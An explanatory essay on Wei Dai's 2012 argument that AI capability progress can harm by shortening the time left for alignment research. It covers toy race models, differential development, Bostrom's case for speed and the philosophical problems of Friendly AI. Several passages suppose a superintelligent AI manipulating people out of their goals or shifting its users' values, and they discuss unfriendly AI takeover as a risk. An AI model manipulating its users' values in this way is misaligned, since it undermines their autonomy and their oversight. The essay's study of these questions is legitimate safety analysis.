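# Wei Dai's "Reframing the Problem of AI Progress": AI speed and philosophical progress

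## What did Wei Dai argue in 2012?

*Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* is a two-paragraph essay that the computer engineer Wei Dai posted on the web forum LessWrong on 12 April 2012. Dai argues that progress in artificial intelligence can do harm through its timing, even when no single step is dangerous. At some point somebody will be able to build a mind far more capable than any human, and by then humanity needs to know how to make such a mind share human values. Research that brings that date closer without supplying this knowledge leaves less time to solve a problem that Dai considered very hard.

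Outside this field Dai is best known for cryptography. He wrote Crypto++, a library of encryption code first released in 1995, and in 1998 he proposed b-money, a scheme for electronic cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. He also spent years on mailing lists about the future of technology, whose members included Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on reasoning and AI. Many of the arguments there were about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter put the institute's 2010 budget at about $500,000.

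These writers used "superintelligence" to mean an entity, either an AI or an enhanced human, that is much more capable than any present-day human. They called a superintelligent AI "Friendly" if it shared human values and unfriendly if it did not. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. Safety research aims to make advanced AI act as people want and leave a good future.

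Forum members often discussed AI strategy in spring 2012. On 31 March, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) published *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, as part of a longer series. The series took its opening question from Dai: in what direction should people nudge the future to get a good outcome? Its readers were debating how to avoid an arms race, which problems were safe to discuss in public, and whether to attempt a Friendly AI directly or make humans smarter first. Much of the discussion assumed an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and soon far surpasses humans.

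### The trouble with the word "risk"

Dai thought this picture was too narrow. In *against "AI risk"*, the post just before his essay, he listed dangers that it left out, including a highly destructive war, the spread of bad philosophies that override our values, and a "Malthusian" world in which minds running as software multiply until each has barely enough to live on. Carl Shulman replied that several of these already were AI risks, because standard definitions of AI include human minds running as software. He added that biological dangers seemed smaller to him and already received vastly more money. Dai answered that most people who hear "AI risk" think specifically of a newly built machine that rapidly destroys civilisation.

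On the morning of 12 April he also complained in the comments that the phrase brings to mind physics catastrophes and asteroid strikes, and so lets AI researchers think their work is acceptable as long as it has little chance of immediately destroying the Earth. The Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which another commenter mentioned, is an example of such a catastrophe worry. Physicists can settle a worry of that kind by calculation and then continue their work. An AI researcher who applies the same test to his own program sees that it obviously will not end the world, so he also continues.

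A commenter offered this excuse almost at once, saying they could imagine writing a proof generator far beyond human ability that shared no human values yet did nothing in the real world. Dai called this the same trap, since someone else could use the design's ideas in a system that does act on the world. The commenter then pictured a future full of problem-solving tools with no will of their own, where a self-willed AI would have no advantage. Dai answered that a superintelligent AI could read a person's writings, model that person, and find arguments that would talk them out of their goals. He accepted that a human with the same tools could do this too, and thought it made his point stronger, because he was attacking the belief that AI progress is safe as long as the AI has no will to act.

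Dai expanded the original comment into the new essay within about ten hours. The essay opens with a parody by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, of a researcher who finds the danger fascinating, recommends that someone look into it, and goes back to work because he believes his own research has no chance of producing a superintelligence.

### The argument in steps

The argument in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* involves a deadline. Humanity must know how to make a superintelligence share its values by the time one can be built.

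1. The real task is to build, or become, a superintelligence that shares our values.
2. This task seems very difficult.
3. Some AI progress brings the deadline closer and contributes nothing to the solution.
4. Therefore such progress is bad, including progress that poses no immediate danger.

Dai writes that humanity must meet the deadline "or be stuck with something very suboptimal even if it doesn't kill us". Extinction is therefore only one way to fail. People might live on comfortably enough under a superintelligence that cares about a fraction of what they care about, but Dai would count the future as lost if nobody could change the arrangement afterwards. This is why he objects to a word that suggests a small chance of a sudden disaster. He is also worried about "slow steady progress towards losing the future".

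The conclusion needs two further assumptions that Dai leaves unstated. The first is that somebody is using the time before the deadline to work on the problem and would get further with thirty years than with twenty. The second is that losing that time does more harm than the progress does good along the way, for instance in medicine. Differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, rests on a similar comparison.

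The argument is strongest if the task is hard but solvable, so that the solution and the deadline might fall fairly close together. Humanity would finish an easy task long before the deadline, even with a few years less to work on it, and extra years would not help solve a hopeless one.

### Why the task might be so hard

Dai asserts the difficulty in 2012 without defending it, but he had given a reason the year before in a LessWrong post on strategy. He argued that there must be a minimum level of intelligence below which the chance of building a Friendly AI is negligible. The minimum for building any superintelligent AI can't be higher than this, because a Friendly AI has to meet every requirement that an unfriendly one does, and more. It would be a surprising coincidence if the two minimums were equal, so the one for a Friendly AI is probably higher. Since humans seem at best barely clever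 enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, they may well not be clever enough to build a Friendly one. Dai thought the chance of success was low even with unlimited money.

The inference depends on the word "barely", because if humans clear the lower bar with plenty of room, they may clear the higher one too. One commenter remarked that humans look just barely smart enough to do many things when those things first become possible. Another objection was that people build with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates, as it did between the invention of windmills and that of space shuttles. A sceptic pointed out that probability theory, utility theory and the formal theory of causation were all developed in the last five centuries, and could not believe that after another five humanity would be only just able to build an AI.

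Dai replied that the relevant period was a hundred years at most, since uploaded or enhanced humans would probably arrive within that time anyway. He also doubted that accumulation works at every level of ability. Physical intuition and trial and error might be enough to build a windmill, but a space shuttle needs higher mathematics, which people below a certain level cannot understand, let alone invent. The person who gave the windmill example granted that a Friendly AI would take longer to develop, all else being equal, but noted that Dai had written about intelligence, not time.

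That correction weakens the 2011 argument but not the 2012 one. A threshold above human ability would suggest that unaided humans should not attempt the task at all, which was the view Dai leaned toward. The 2012 argument, based on the deadline, requires only that learning to build a safe superintelligence takes longer than learning to build an unsafe one.

### Which debates were beside the point

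In the second paragraph of *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* Dai turns to how people argue about all this. He names three disputes and calls them largely beside the point for judging how serious the problem is: whether an intelligence explosion is possible, whether a superintelligence can have arbitrary goals, and how sure anyone is that an unfriendly one will destroy civilisation. A superintelligence that arrives gradually still arrives, and one that spares civilisation may still leave it with a poor future. A critic who wants to deny the importance of the problem must instead defend a different sort of claim, and Dai offers three:

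- Superintelligence is impossible, even a modest one. In that case there is no deadline.
- The future will turn out close to the best possible if everyone just pushes forward their own research. In that case missing the deadline costs little.
- People do not really care very much about the far future and distant strangers, and should pursue AI for its immediate benefits. In that case the cost exists but does not count.

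The word "modest" refers to *Modest Superintelligences*, an earlier post that Dai wrote with doubters of the intelligence explosion in mind. In its scenario, a country raises 100,000 clones of the mathematician John von Neumann and educates them from birth to work together on a single goal. That goal could be to create a second stage, ten billion copies of von Neumann running as software at ten times human speed, and then a third, 10^20 copies at a thousand times human speed. No stage requires a machine that rapidly rewrites itself. Dai put the cost of the clones at around $100 billion, on the order of the Apollo programme, assuming $10 million each. But at that price, 100,000 clones would cost $1 trillion, and $100 billion would pay for only 10,000, the number several commenters used.

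Commenters criticized the biology more than the budget. One pointed out that nobody could clone a human at the time, and that attempts would produce many miscarriages and damaged children for each success. Donald Hobson argued that the clones' intelligence would regress to the mean. If genes account for half of the variation in intelligence and von Neumann was one in a billion, he estimated, a typical clone would be more like one in 500. Another reader calculated one in 750, though the clones would vary and the best of them would be well above that. Dai was ready to drop the cloning if it wasn't worth doing, and instead gather 10,000 of the most able living people to work on the software stage.

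The argument about AI progress hardly depends on whether the scheme is practical. The scheme makes the critic's first position harder to hold, because the critic must now rule out billions of fast, brilliant, cooperating minds, and doubting self-improving software is not enough to do that. A commenter's objection to the clones even supports Dai's argument. The commenter asked what would happen if the clones decided to shape the future by their own values alone. This is the same problem as building a superintelligence that shares our values, even though no AI is involved, and it explains why Dai wrote "build or become".

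Dai wrote that an intelligence explosion still affects strategy. If one occurred, a project that narrowly won the race to emulate human minds could turn its small lead into a large victory. Without one, the project would need a wide lead, or competition would probably end in the Malthusian world.

### What the commenters found

The most searching reply to *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* came from a commenter who broadly agreed with Dai. The commenter observed that the framing works only for people who refuse to settle for "good enough" when something better is possible, and who believe that the default future is much worse than the better ones available. The best available support for the second belief was the high risk of an AI indifferent to human values. But that risk depends on the "orthogonality" of values and power, the idea that great ability can go with almost any goal, so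 Dai's premise relied on one of the debates he had set aside.

Dai agreed, and joked that the framing might appeal to AI researchers who liked the idea of optimality. However, he thought it was too early to conclude that orthogonality is true, and feared that leading with it would invite people to dismiss the whole case. He suggested starting with the Malthusian scenario, or with a weaker claim, for anyone who did not already see that the default is far from the best. The commenter offered the weaker claim that most ways of building a general AI would probably miss human values even if the builders tried to hit them, and that a more powerful design would only make the consequences worse. Dai was content with that, and wanted people to offer several lines of argument so that the debate would not center on any single one.

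The objection about "good enough" still holds after this exchange. Dai refers in his parenthesis to a "very suboptimal" future, while his critic has to show that the future will be "close to the best possible". Many futures that are decent and free, but well short of the best, fit neither description. Someone who expects such a future and would be satisfied with it can reject Dai's conclusion without holding any of the three positions. To persuade that person, Dai needs evidence about how bad the default is, which is partly what the disputes over arbitrary goals and the destruction of civilisation are about.

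Another commenter called the three positions a false dilemma, since someone might think that superintelligence cannot arise quickly, or that humans will improve their own intelligence long before anyone solves AI. Dai said he had never meant the list to be complete, and that he would ask a person who expected human improvement to come first how to do it safely. Someone else added that "growing out of humans" does not automatically preserve values, however slowly it happens.

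The list of three positions also omits the views that the task is not hard and that ordinary AI progress helps with it. One commenter took the second view, doubting that anyone could solve a problem they knew virtually nothing about. The commenter wrote that nobody could have designed provably secure online banking before the internet existed, and that real progress towards dangerous AI might have to come before anyone can make it safe. If so, much capability research does contribute to the solution, and Dai's conclusion applies to less of it than he supposed.

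The boundary of "AI progress" is also unclear. A reader asked whether it included statistics, speech recognition or self-driving cars. Dai conceded that he saw no natural place to draw the line and that his argument extends to computer hardware, so any group of researchers could ask why he was picking on them. "I'm not sure what to do about this," he wrote. He had applied the argument to his own work by turning down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory, his theory of rational choice, and arguing against anyone publishing such papers. He did not expect to stop AI progress but hoped to slow it, by means ranging from persuading researchers to hiring some of them to work in secret.

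Dai doesn't mention philosophy in the essay. He says that a solution is missing and leaves open whether it will come from engineering, mathematics or somewhere else. The view that the missing knowledge is largely philosophical comes from his other writing. In the 2011 strategy post, he held that the choice between building a Friendly AI and enhancing humans first involves a great deal of "logical and philosophical uncertainty". In the discussion below it, he listed metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people make progress on them, among the topics that would help build a friendly AI but not an unfriendly one. He touched on the same concern under *against “AI risk”*, in the exchange about an AI that argues people out of their goals. He asked whether the commenter's tools could protect a mind from such manipulation while still letting it make "genuine moral/philosophical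 progress". He thought anyone who could build that protection would have pretty much solved the problem of Friendly AI already.

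## When does AI research make matters worse?

Dai's argument is related to an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive, which Nick Bostrom (2002) called differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He meant that people should "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up useful ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. Bostrom doubted that bans would be enough. Somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and commercially attractive, and for something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which comes first. For example, they can pay for vaccines and antiviral drugs while holding back biological weapons.

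Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies whose development should be sped up. He wrote that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and help people build defences against nanoweapons sooner. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. This reasoning works if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can use the extra years to learn how to make it safe, that is a reason to wait.

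Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon applied the policy within AI research in their 2012 book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety to outpace work on capability, so that people could build safe superhuman AI before they could build any other kind. Dai is also concerned with the order of progress, and he adds a reason to object to research that looks harmless. Bostrom had called a development "neutral" for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally. In Dai's view, an advance in AI that threatens nobody can still do harm by using up time that safety research needs.

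### A race between two rates

Dai gave no formula, but a toy model with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose that each year there is a chance *a* that somebody builds an unsafe superintelligence and a chance *s* that somebody finds the solution, and that whichever happens first settles the matter for good. Ignore the small chance that both happen in the same year. In whatever year the race ends, the odds that it ended well are *s* to *a*, so the overall chance that the solution comes first is

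*s* / (*s* + *a*)

With *s* at 1% and *a* at 3%, the chance of success is 25%. In the case Dai had in mind, pure capability research raises *a* to 4%. No single year becomes much more dangerous, but the chance of success falls by a fifth, to 20%.

Dual-use research, which helps make AI both safe and more capable, can raise or lower the chance of success. If it adds half a percentage point to both rates, the chance of success rises to 30%, even though the yearly danger rises from 3% to 3.5%, because half a point is a larger share of 1% than of 3%. In general, research improves the odds if it raises *s* by a larger percentage than *a*. Here, that means adding more than a third as much to *s* as to *a*. Research that raises both rates by the same percentage brings the result forward without changing the odds.

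That rule seems generous to dual-use work. Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, arrived at a much stricter one because they assumed that each goal requires a fixed amount of research. In their example, the world is 200 units of research away from an unfriendly AI and 2,000 units away from a friendly one. Safety research then has to advance ten times as fast as capability research, and a project does net harm if its "leakage ratio", the units of capability research it produces per unit of safety research, exceeds 0.1. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 would pass, and a rat simulation with 0.17 would fail despite its contribution to safety.

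They also considered a group that tries to do all the necessary safety research itself. With no leakage, its output would have to be ten times the rest of the world's capability research. With a leakage ratio of 0.05, it would have to be twenty times as much, and at 0.1 no amount would be enough.

The two models disagree because a unit of work covers less of a bigger problem. If the safety problem is ten times the size of the capability problem, dual-use research that adds half a point to *a* might add only a twentieth of a point to *s*. The chance of success would then fall from 25% to about 23%. So the generous result assumes that dual-use work raises both rates by equal amounts, which someone who thinks safety is much the harder problem has little reason to believe. Both models also assume that whoever finishes first determines the whole outcome. As acknowledged in the comments on Gooen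 and Shovelain's post, their model is not very useful if people will have a long time to work on an AI's values while it develops.

### The exchange with Nesov

Dai worried that even research on Friendly AI could bring an unfriendly one closer, and he questioned whether anyone should encourage such research in public. Vladimir Nesov, also a LessWrong regular, replied that Dai needed to distinguish the risk within a given period from the risk of never solving the problem. Research can make the next twenty years more dangerous and still make eventual success more likely, as in the dual-use example above. Nesov recalled putting the risk of never building a Friendly AI at about 95% if people worked on it before anyone could emulate human minds, and 97% if they did not. On these figures, early research raises the chance of success from 3% to 5%, which he thought was worthwhile even though the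 numbers are small.

Dai answered that he was also talking about eventual success, but that Nesov had considered only one way to achieve it. People might first enhance human intelligence, or win the race to emulate human minds, and then leave the problem to better minds. Open research on Friendly AI leaves less time for these routes if it makes an unfriendly AI likely to come sooner.

To include this in the toy model, suppose another route has a 3% chance of succeeding each year and dual-use AI research doesn't help it. The chance of a good outcome is now (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 3), or 57.1%. The same dual-use work as before, which adds half a point to both *s* and *a*, lowers it to 4.5 / 8, or 56.3%. The loss is small, but without the second route the same work raised the chance. With two good routes, a good outcome is already more likely than the bad one, so adding the same amount to both sides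 reduces the good outcomes' share of the total.

The break-even point is a 2% yearly chance for the alternative route. The good and bad rates are then equal, and the dual-use work makes no difference. If the alternative has only a 0.5% chance, the work helps again, raising the chance of success from 33% to 36%. Nesov in effect gave a low estimate of the alternative's chance. He agreed that it would be better to sacrifice the present attempt if the later one had a real chance and the present one did not. But he thought the later attempt also had only a tiny chance, mostly because the danger from unfriendly AI would keep growing in the meantime and the race for emulation would be hard to win.

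Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008. He compared enhancing humans to inflating a bird to the size of a 747, and wrote that waiting for the bird could be fatal if building the plane is easier. One commenter pointed out to Dai that enhanced humans might also choose to speed up AI, in which case human enhancement would add to the danger too.

Nesov and Dai also disagreed about timing. Nesov proposed open research early on, when there was hardly any theory to leak, and a closed project near the end. The open phase would show when people understood enough to begin the closed one, and would attract talented young mathematicians to it. Dai objected that this plan assumed unenhanced humans would make the final attempt. He also thought open research would have to end well before the closed project began, because a research community does not stop on request.

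### Why research is hard to sort

Avoiding harmful research requires knowing what each kind of research would help to build. In 2011 Dai suggested that people interested in Friendly AI keep to topics that would not equally help to build an unfriendly one. He classed metaphilosophy and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, as "single use". He thought logical uncertainty was "dual use", as was decision theory to a lesser extent. Research on logical uncertainty studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Dai doubted that anyone could keep the dual-use results secret for long.

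Dai later lost some confidence in this sorting. He wrote that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop once the work has momentum. He had begun to worry that decision theory was dangerous, and was having trouble getting even himself to stop. The problems also lead into one another. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. Solving this seems to require an account of what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty, even though it looks like a question purely about values. A project can pick cautious people at the start, but their publications will attract others who are less cautious or who want academic credit.

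A commenter on *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* asked what an ordinary AI researcher who accepts its argument should do. Such a researcher can seldom tell in advance which topics will advance capability. The field also gives its best jobs to people with impressive demonstrations, so a researcher who avoids topics likely to advance capability ends up with less influence over the next generation of students. Dai called this a hard problem and had no answer, either to it or to a reader who asked what counts as "AI progress".

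The difficulty of sorting research is a bigger problem for the policy than for the argument. Some research may shorten the time available and add nothing to the solution, even if nobody can reliably say which. But a funder who wants to act on the argument needs at least a rough guess, and a wrong guess about dual-use work can turn a benefit into a harm.

### Learning by building

If the commenter who compared AI safety to online banking was right, *s* stays near zero until AI reaches a certain level of capability. Slowing research before that point would only delay useful safety work. In reply to Gooen and Shovelain, Jessica Taylor raised the related possibility that safety research might reduce the problem of Friendly AI to an ordinary AI problem, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Progress on that ordinary problem would then help solve Friendly AI.

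Someone who holds Dai's view can accept much of this, since his premise doesn't apply to research that contributes to the solution. The important factor is then how long people have between the first systems that can teach them something and the first that they can't correct. Capability research before that interval may help, and research that shortens it does harm. Taylor also saw a danger in her own proposal. The builders of a Friendly AI would need powerful capabilities, which would probably be enough to build an unfriendly AI before the friendly one was ready, so the builders would have to keep them secret until then.

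A newer form of the objection is that AI could do much of the safety research itself. Dai responded to this on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI might be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other things, because training needs either a lot of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and neither is available in these fields. If he is right, more capable AI raises *a* faster than *s*.

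### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, and without it everyone now alive will die. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes his reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom's models include safety progress, a preference for earlier benefits, and differences in the quality of life before and after superintelligence. He concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of the models, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability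 exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A rough calculation shows why the results favour speed. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If a successful superintelligence would save everyone still alive, a year's delay benefits people alive today only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. A year might well achieve that early in a serious safety effort, but it might not once progress on safety slows.

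The calculation counts only people who are alive now, as does Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His note to the LessWrong version explains that the paper leaves out the impersonal view, which also counts people who could live later, and he told a reader in the discussion of the paper that he would not necessarily endorse the narrower view all things considered. This makes the paper a careful defence of a position Dai named in 2012, that people should pursue AI for its immediate benefits because they do not care much about the far future. For anyone who does care about the far future, even a small reduction in the chance of losing it can justify years of delay. Another reader complained that Bostrom says little about how likely people are to extend life without superintelligence, although Bostrom accepts that this would push the best date back considerably.

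Dai has moved the other way. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people will probably fail to reduce at least one of several AI risks to an acceptable level, even setting aside the risk of AI takeover. These include the mistreatment of conscious AIs and the concentration of power.

The other drawback of waiting for superintelligence, which Bostrom raised in 2002, is that pandemics, wars and new weapons remain possible in the meantime. Suppose these have a 1% chance each year of ending the race badly. With *s* at 1% and *a* at 3%, the chance of success drops from 25% to 20%. A general slowdown that halves both *s* and *a* lowers it further, to about 17%, because the world spends longer exposed to the other dangers. Halving *a* alone raises it to about 29%. These dangers are therefore a good argument against stopping everything, but a weaker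 one against slowing capability research while safety research continues.

### Hanson's charge of "value totalitarianism"

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the aim itself. In a 2012 response to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter "Intelligence Explosion", he treated their worry as an old conflict between generations. He argued that human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. People now live to see their successors become both stronger and different, and older generations dislike the result. It matters little to Hanson whether those successors are machines or biological.

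Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until somebody knew how to give AI stable and desirable goals. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism. "Value totalitarians" would give up growth in capacity to keep control of values, as totalitarian rulers give up economic growth to keep political control. For the plan to succeed, either every team building AI would have to agree on good values, or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but he accepted that it was one of the options to consider.

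The person who reposted the comment answered that we can call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, but that this is no reason to treat it like a child. Builders also have to choose some design, so giving an AI friendly goals is no more brainwashing than giving it unfriendly ones. Another commenter noted that human generations differ over things like religion and whom to fight, and that children seldom have both the power and the will to exterminate their parents.

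These replies address the analogy better than the problem of power. Hanson's last condition still applies. If one careless team is enough to lose the race, somebody has to restrain that team. Dai's 2012 proposals relied mostly on persuasion, which leaves the least careful teams at work. A pause of several decades would require much more than persuasion.

### Can anyone change the order?

In *Differential technology development*, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues (2022) write that the approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They find that both are "sometimes viable", and cite low-emission energy as a case where policy has changed the timing.

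Anders Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws on the same research, examines the record of bans in more detail. None of the bans he considers was completely effective, but bans tend to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, and if one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning with little trouble because hardly anyone wanted it. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy.

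Advanced AI fits neither pattern well. The data centres that train the strongest models are large and easy to see, but demand is enormous, many companies and states are involved, and a new algorithm spreads as easily as encryption software did. Research can also have uses that are hard to foresee. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks predictions are least reliable for general-purpose technologies because their effects vary so much.

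He is more hopeful about speeding up protective technologies than about slowing dangerous ones. If many groups could each release something harmful, it takes only one mistaken group to release it. Likewise, a good safety project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others misjudge it. People also tend to agree more about what makes a technology safer than about whether the technology is good. His clearest example is quantum-resistant encryption, which engineers are developing before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption.

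That example has advantages that Dai's problem may lack. The engineers know what threat they face, can test a proposed solution against fairly clear criteria, and are improving an established technology. Sandberg lists similar conditions for a technical fix to work. AI safety engineering meets some of them, and funders can probably speed it up. But Dai believes the missing knowledge is largely philosophical. If he is right, there is no agreed test for a correct answer, and it is much less clear that more money would bring the answer sooner.

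## Must philosophy lag behind AI?

Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) describes the philosophical questions he had in mind. He argued that an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future would need answers from every major area of philosophy.

Such an AI has to know which outcomes are good, and this depends partly on which beings can have good or bad lives. Dai has wondered whether these include insects and algorithms that learn by reward. If some algorithms can suffer, a civilisation that runs trillions of them could do enormous harm without noticing. More recently, Dai wrote that solving AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, which is a notoriously hard problem.

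The AI also needs a way to make decisions. Philosophers test theories of choice on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. People who take only the closed box leave richer on average, but people who take both argue that their choice can't change what is inside. The puzzle is less artificial for AIs, which may be able to predict one another by reading each other's code. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks AIs with the wrong approach to decision theory could plausibly cause catastrophe in conflicts and negotiations.

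Infinite quantities also cause problems. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, adding a billion more doesn't change the total, so an AI that aims to maximise total happiness would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The introductory page *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* lists infinity among the subjects on which an AI might hold bad assumptions and still have enough practical intelligence to cause a disaster.

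### Five ways it could still go well

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argues that a good long-term future requires right answers to many questions of this kind, and that humans find them hard. At first he could think of only three ways for AI to go well in this respect, assuming that everything else about it did. Other people later suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic:

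1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do the philosophy.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and humans spend thousands or millions of years working out the answers.
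5. AIs stay under their users' correction, enough users care about getting philosophy right, and nothing disastrous happens before they succeed.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on any of these routes. To program the answers in advance, for example, the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI could face until the end of the universe.

Dai calls an AI "white-box" if it follows an explicit theory of how to do philosophy, which its builders would understand. A "black-box" AI copies or consults human philosophers, and its builders need not know what those philosophers are doing. He considers the white-box design perhaps the most promising. So few people have tried to solve metaphilosophy that there is no strong evidence that it is beyond human ability, though nobody has a clear idea how to proceed. The black-box design doesn't require solving metaphilosophy,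 but it is hard to test something that nobody understands. Some versions would also need superhuman power before their philosophy started to work, and it is unclear what would keep them safe until then. Today's language models, which learn from human writing, are much closer to the black-box design.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about AIs that stay under human correction, because the people in charge could use them to work on philosophy later. Dai objected that such an AI might change its users' values, because it would have to consult them often in a fast-moving world and its questions could sway them. Shah suggested that the AI could first help people develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back the risky questions until they had one. But developing that theory would take philosophical work, and Dai doubted that AI would be much help with metaphilosophy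 if humans had made little progress on it first.

A commenter dismissed the list of routes as an argument from lack of imagination, and compared it to the Landau pole, an apparent flaw in some theories of quantum physics. Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of the flaw, yet the quantum theory of electromagnetism became the most precise in physics without anyone fixing it. Dai answered that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard. Another reader asked whether a "pretty good future" really needs all this philosophy. Dai admitted there was a significant chance that humanity would get lucky, but did not want to rely on it. The reader then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, though not as proof that the future is doomed without it, which is about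 as much as the argument supports.

### Philosophy's record

Dai's pessimism comes partly from history. In 2013 he took an "outside view" of the plan to build a Friendly AI directly, judging it by how similar efforts had turned out. He wrote that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have agreed on a final answer to virtually no major problem. The design of a Friendly AI would contain many philosophical assumptions, and the world might be run according to some of them forever.

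One reply was that philosophy's record looks bad because of a selection effect. Physics was once part of philosophy, and when people learn how to solve a kind of problem, they move it into a science. The philosopher David Chalmers has addressed this objection, citing a 2009 survey of about a thousand professional philosophers. Excluding the undecided, they typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 on major questions. Chalmers granted that today's open questions divide physicists too. But he predicted that surveys of each field on its big questions, taken every century since 1611, would have found much less convergence in philosophy than in other fields.

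Dai's own answer was that the problems that left philosophy were generally those whose solutions were easy to check, such as by mathematical proof or experiment. The problems involved in building a Friendly AI do not seem as easy to check, so the successes are weak evidence about them. This is a good answer, and it shows that whether a problem is easy to check matters more than whether it is called philosophical. If people stop calling a problem philosophical once they know how to make progress on it, philosophy will look slow almost by definition.

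Yudkowsky thought the problems were ultimately simple. He did not take academic philosophers' failure to agree on them as a guide to his own chances, because their approach was so different from his. Dai worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to find answers than that he would find wrong ones and believe they were right. One of his examples was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for ideal prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. It looked very good at first, and its originators did not notice the problems that others later found with it.

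The safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether anyone had to solve these problems before building AI. He proposed machines that pursue what people would have chosen if they had thought for longer, or that leave people in control to decide later. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that they seldom all require the same impossible step. Dai replied that "thought longer" and "remain in control" are hard to define, since a powerful AI inevitably influences what people choose. Christiano answered that people can achieve something without formally defining it, and that with or without AI, they must decide how to reflect on their values. Dai responded that without AI they would have far more time to do so. If Christiano is right, people have fewer questions to answer before building AI, but Dai would say that at least one hard question remains.

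### A method that nobody understands

Philosophy's slow progress would be less worrying if people knew how philosophy works, because they could then improve the method or teach it to a machine. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It may be able to solve any problem, but it is very slow, so people have used it to find faster methods for particular kinds of problem, such as logic for mathematics. Dai hopes they can do the same for philosophy itself.

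Wei Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can revise its output any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether it has settled. A machine trained to imitate it might settle on different answers, and observers could not tell.

Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in light of past debate. Machine learning might capture how philosophers evaluate arguments, and a computer could then search for the arguments that score best. But there are few examples of how philosophers come up with ideas, and nobody can observe the gradual changes because they happen inside philosophers' heads. Dai doubts that a system without these two parts would be safe in the long run.

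In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wrote that he was not making much progress alone and that "virtually nobody else" was interested in the problem. He described the views of four people he knew. One expected an aligned AI to leave philosophy to human minds running as software, and another had an idea that would make AIs good philosophers but was too busy to write it up. The third mostly worked on other things, and the fourth considered the problem important and neglected but felt better suited to other safety work.

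A sceptical reader answered that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai found this hard to understand and asked which philosophical questions building a company would answer. The reader replied that it had clarified everything from practical decisions to his own values. It may have, but a company's success does not show whether insects matter morally. The reader also suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and Dai agreed that this was possible. Someone else pointed out that the lack of a correct way would make philosophical work more urgent, since people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing decisions to something smarter.

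### Does AI widen the gap?

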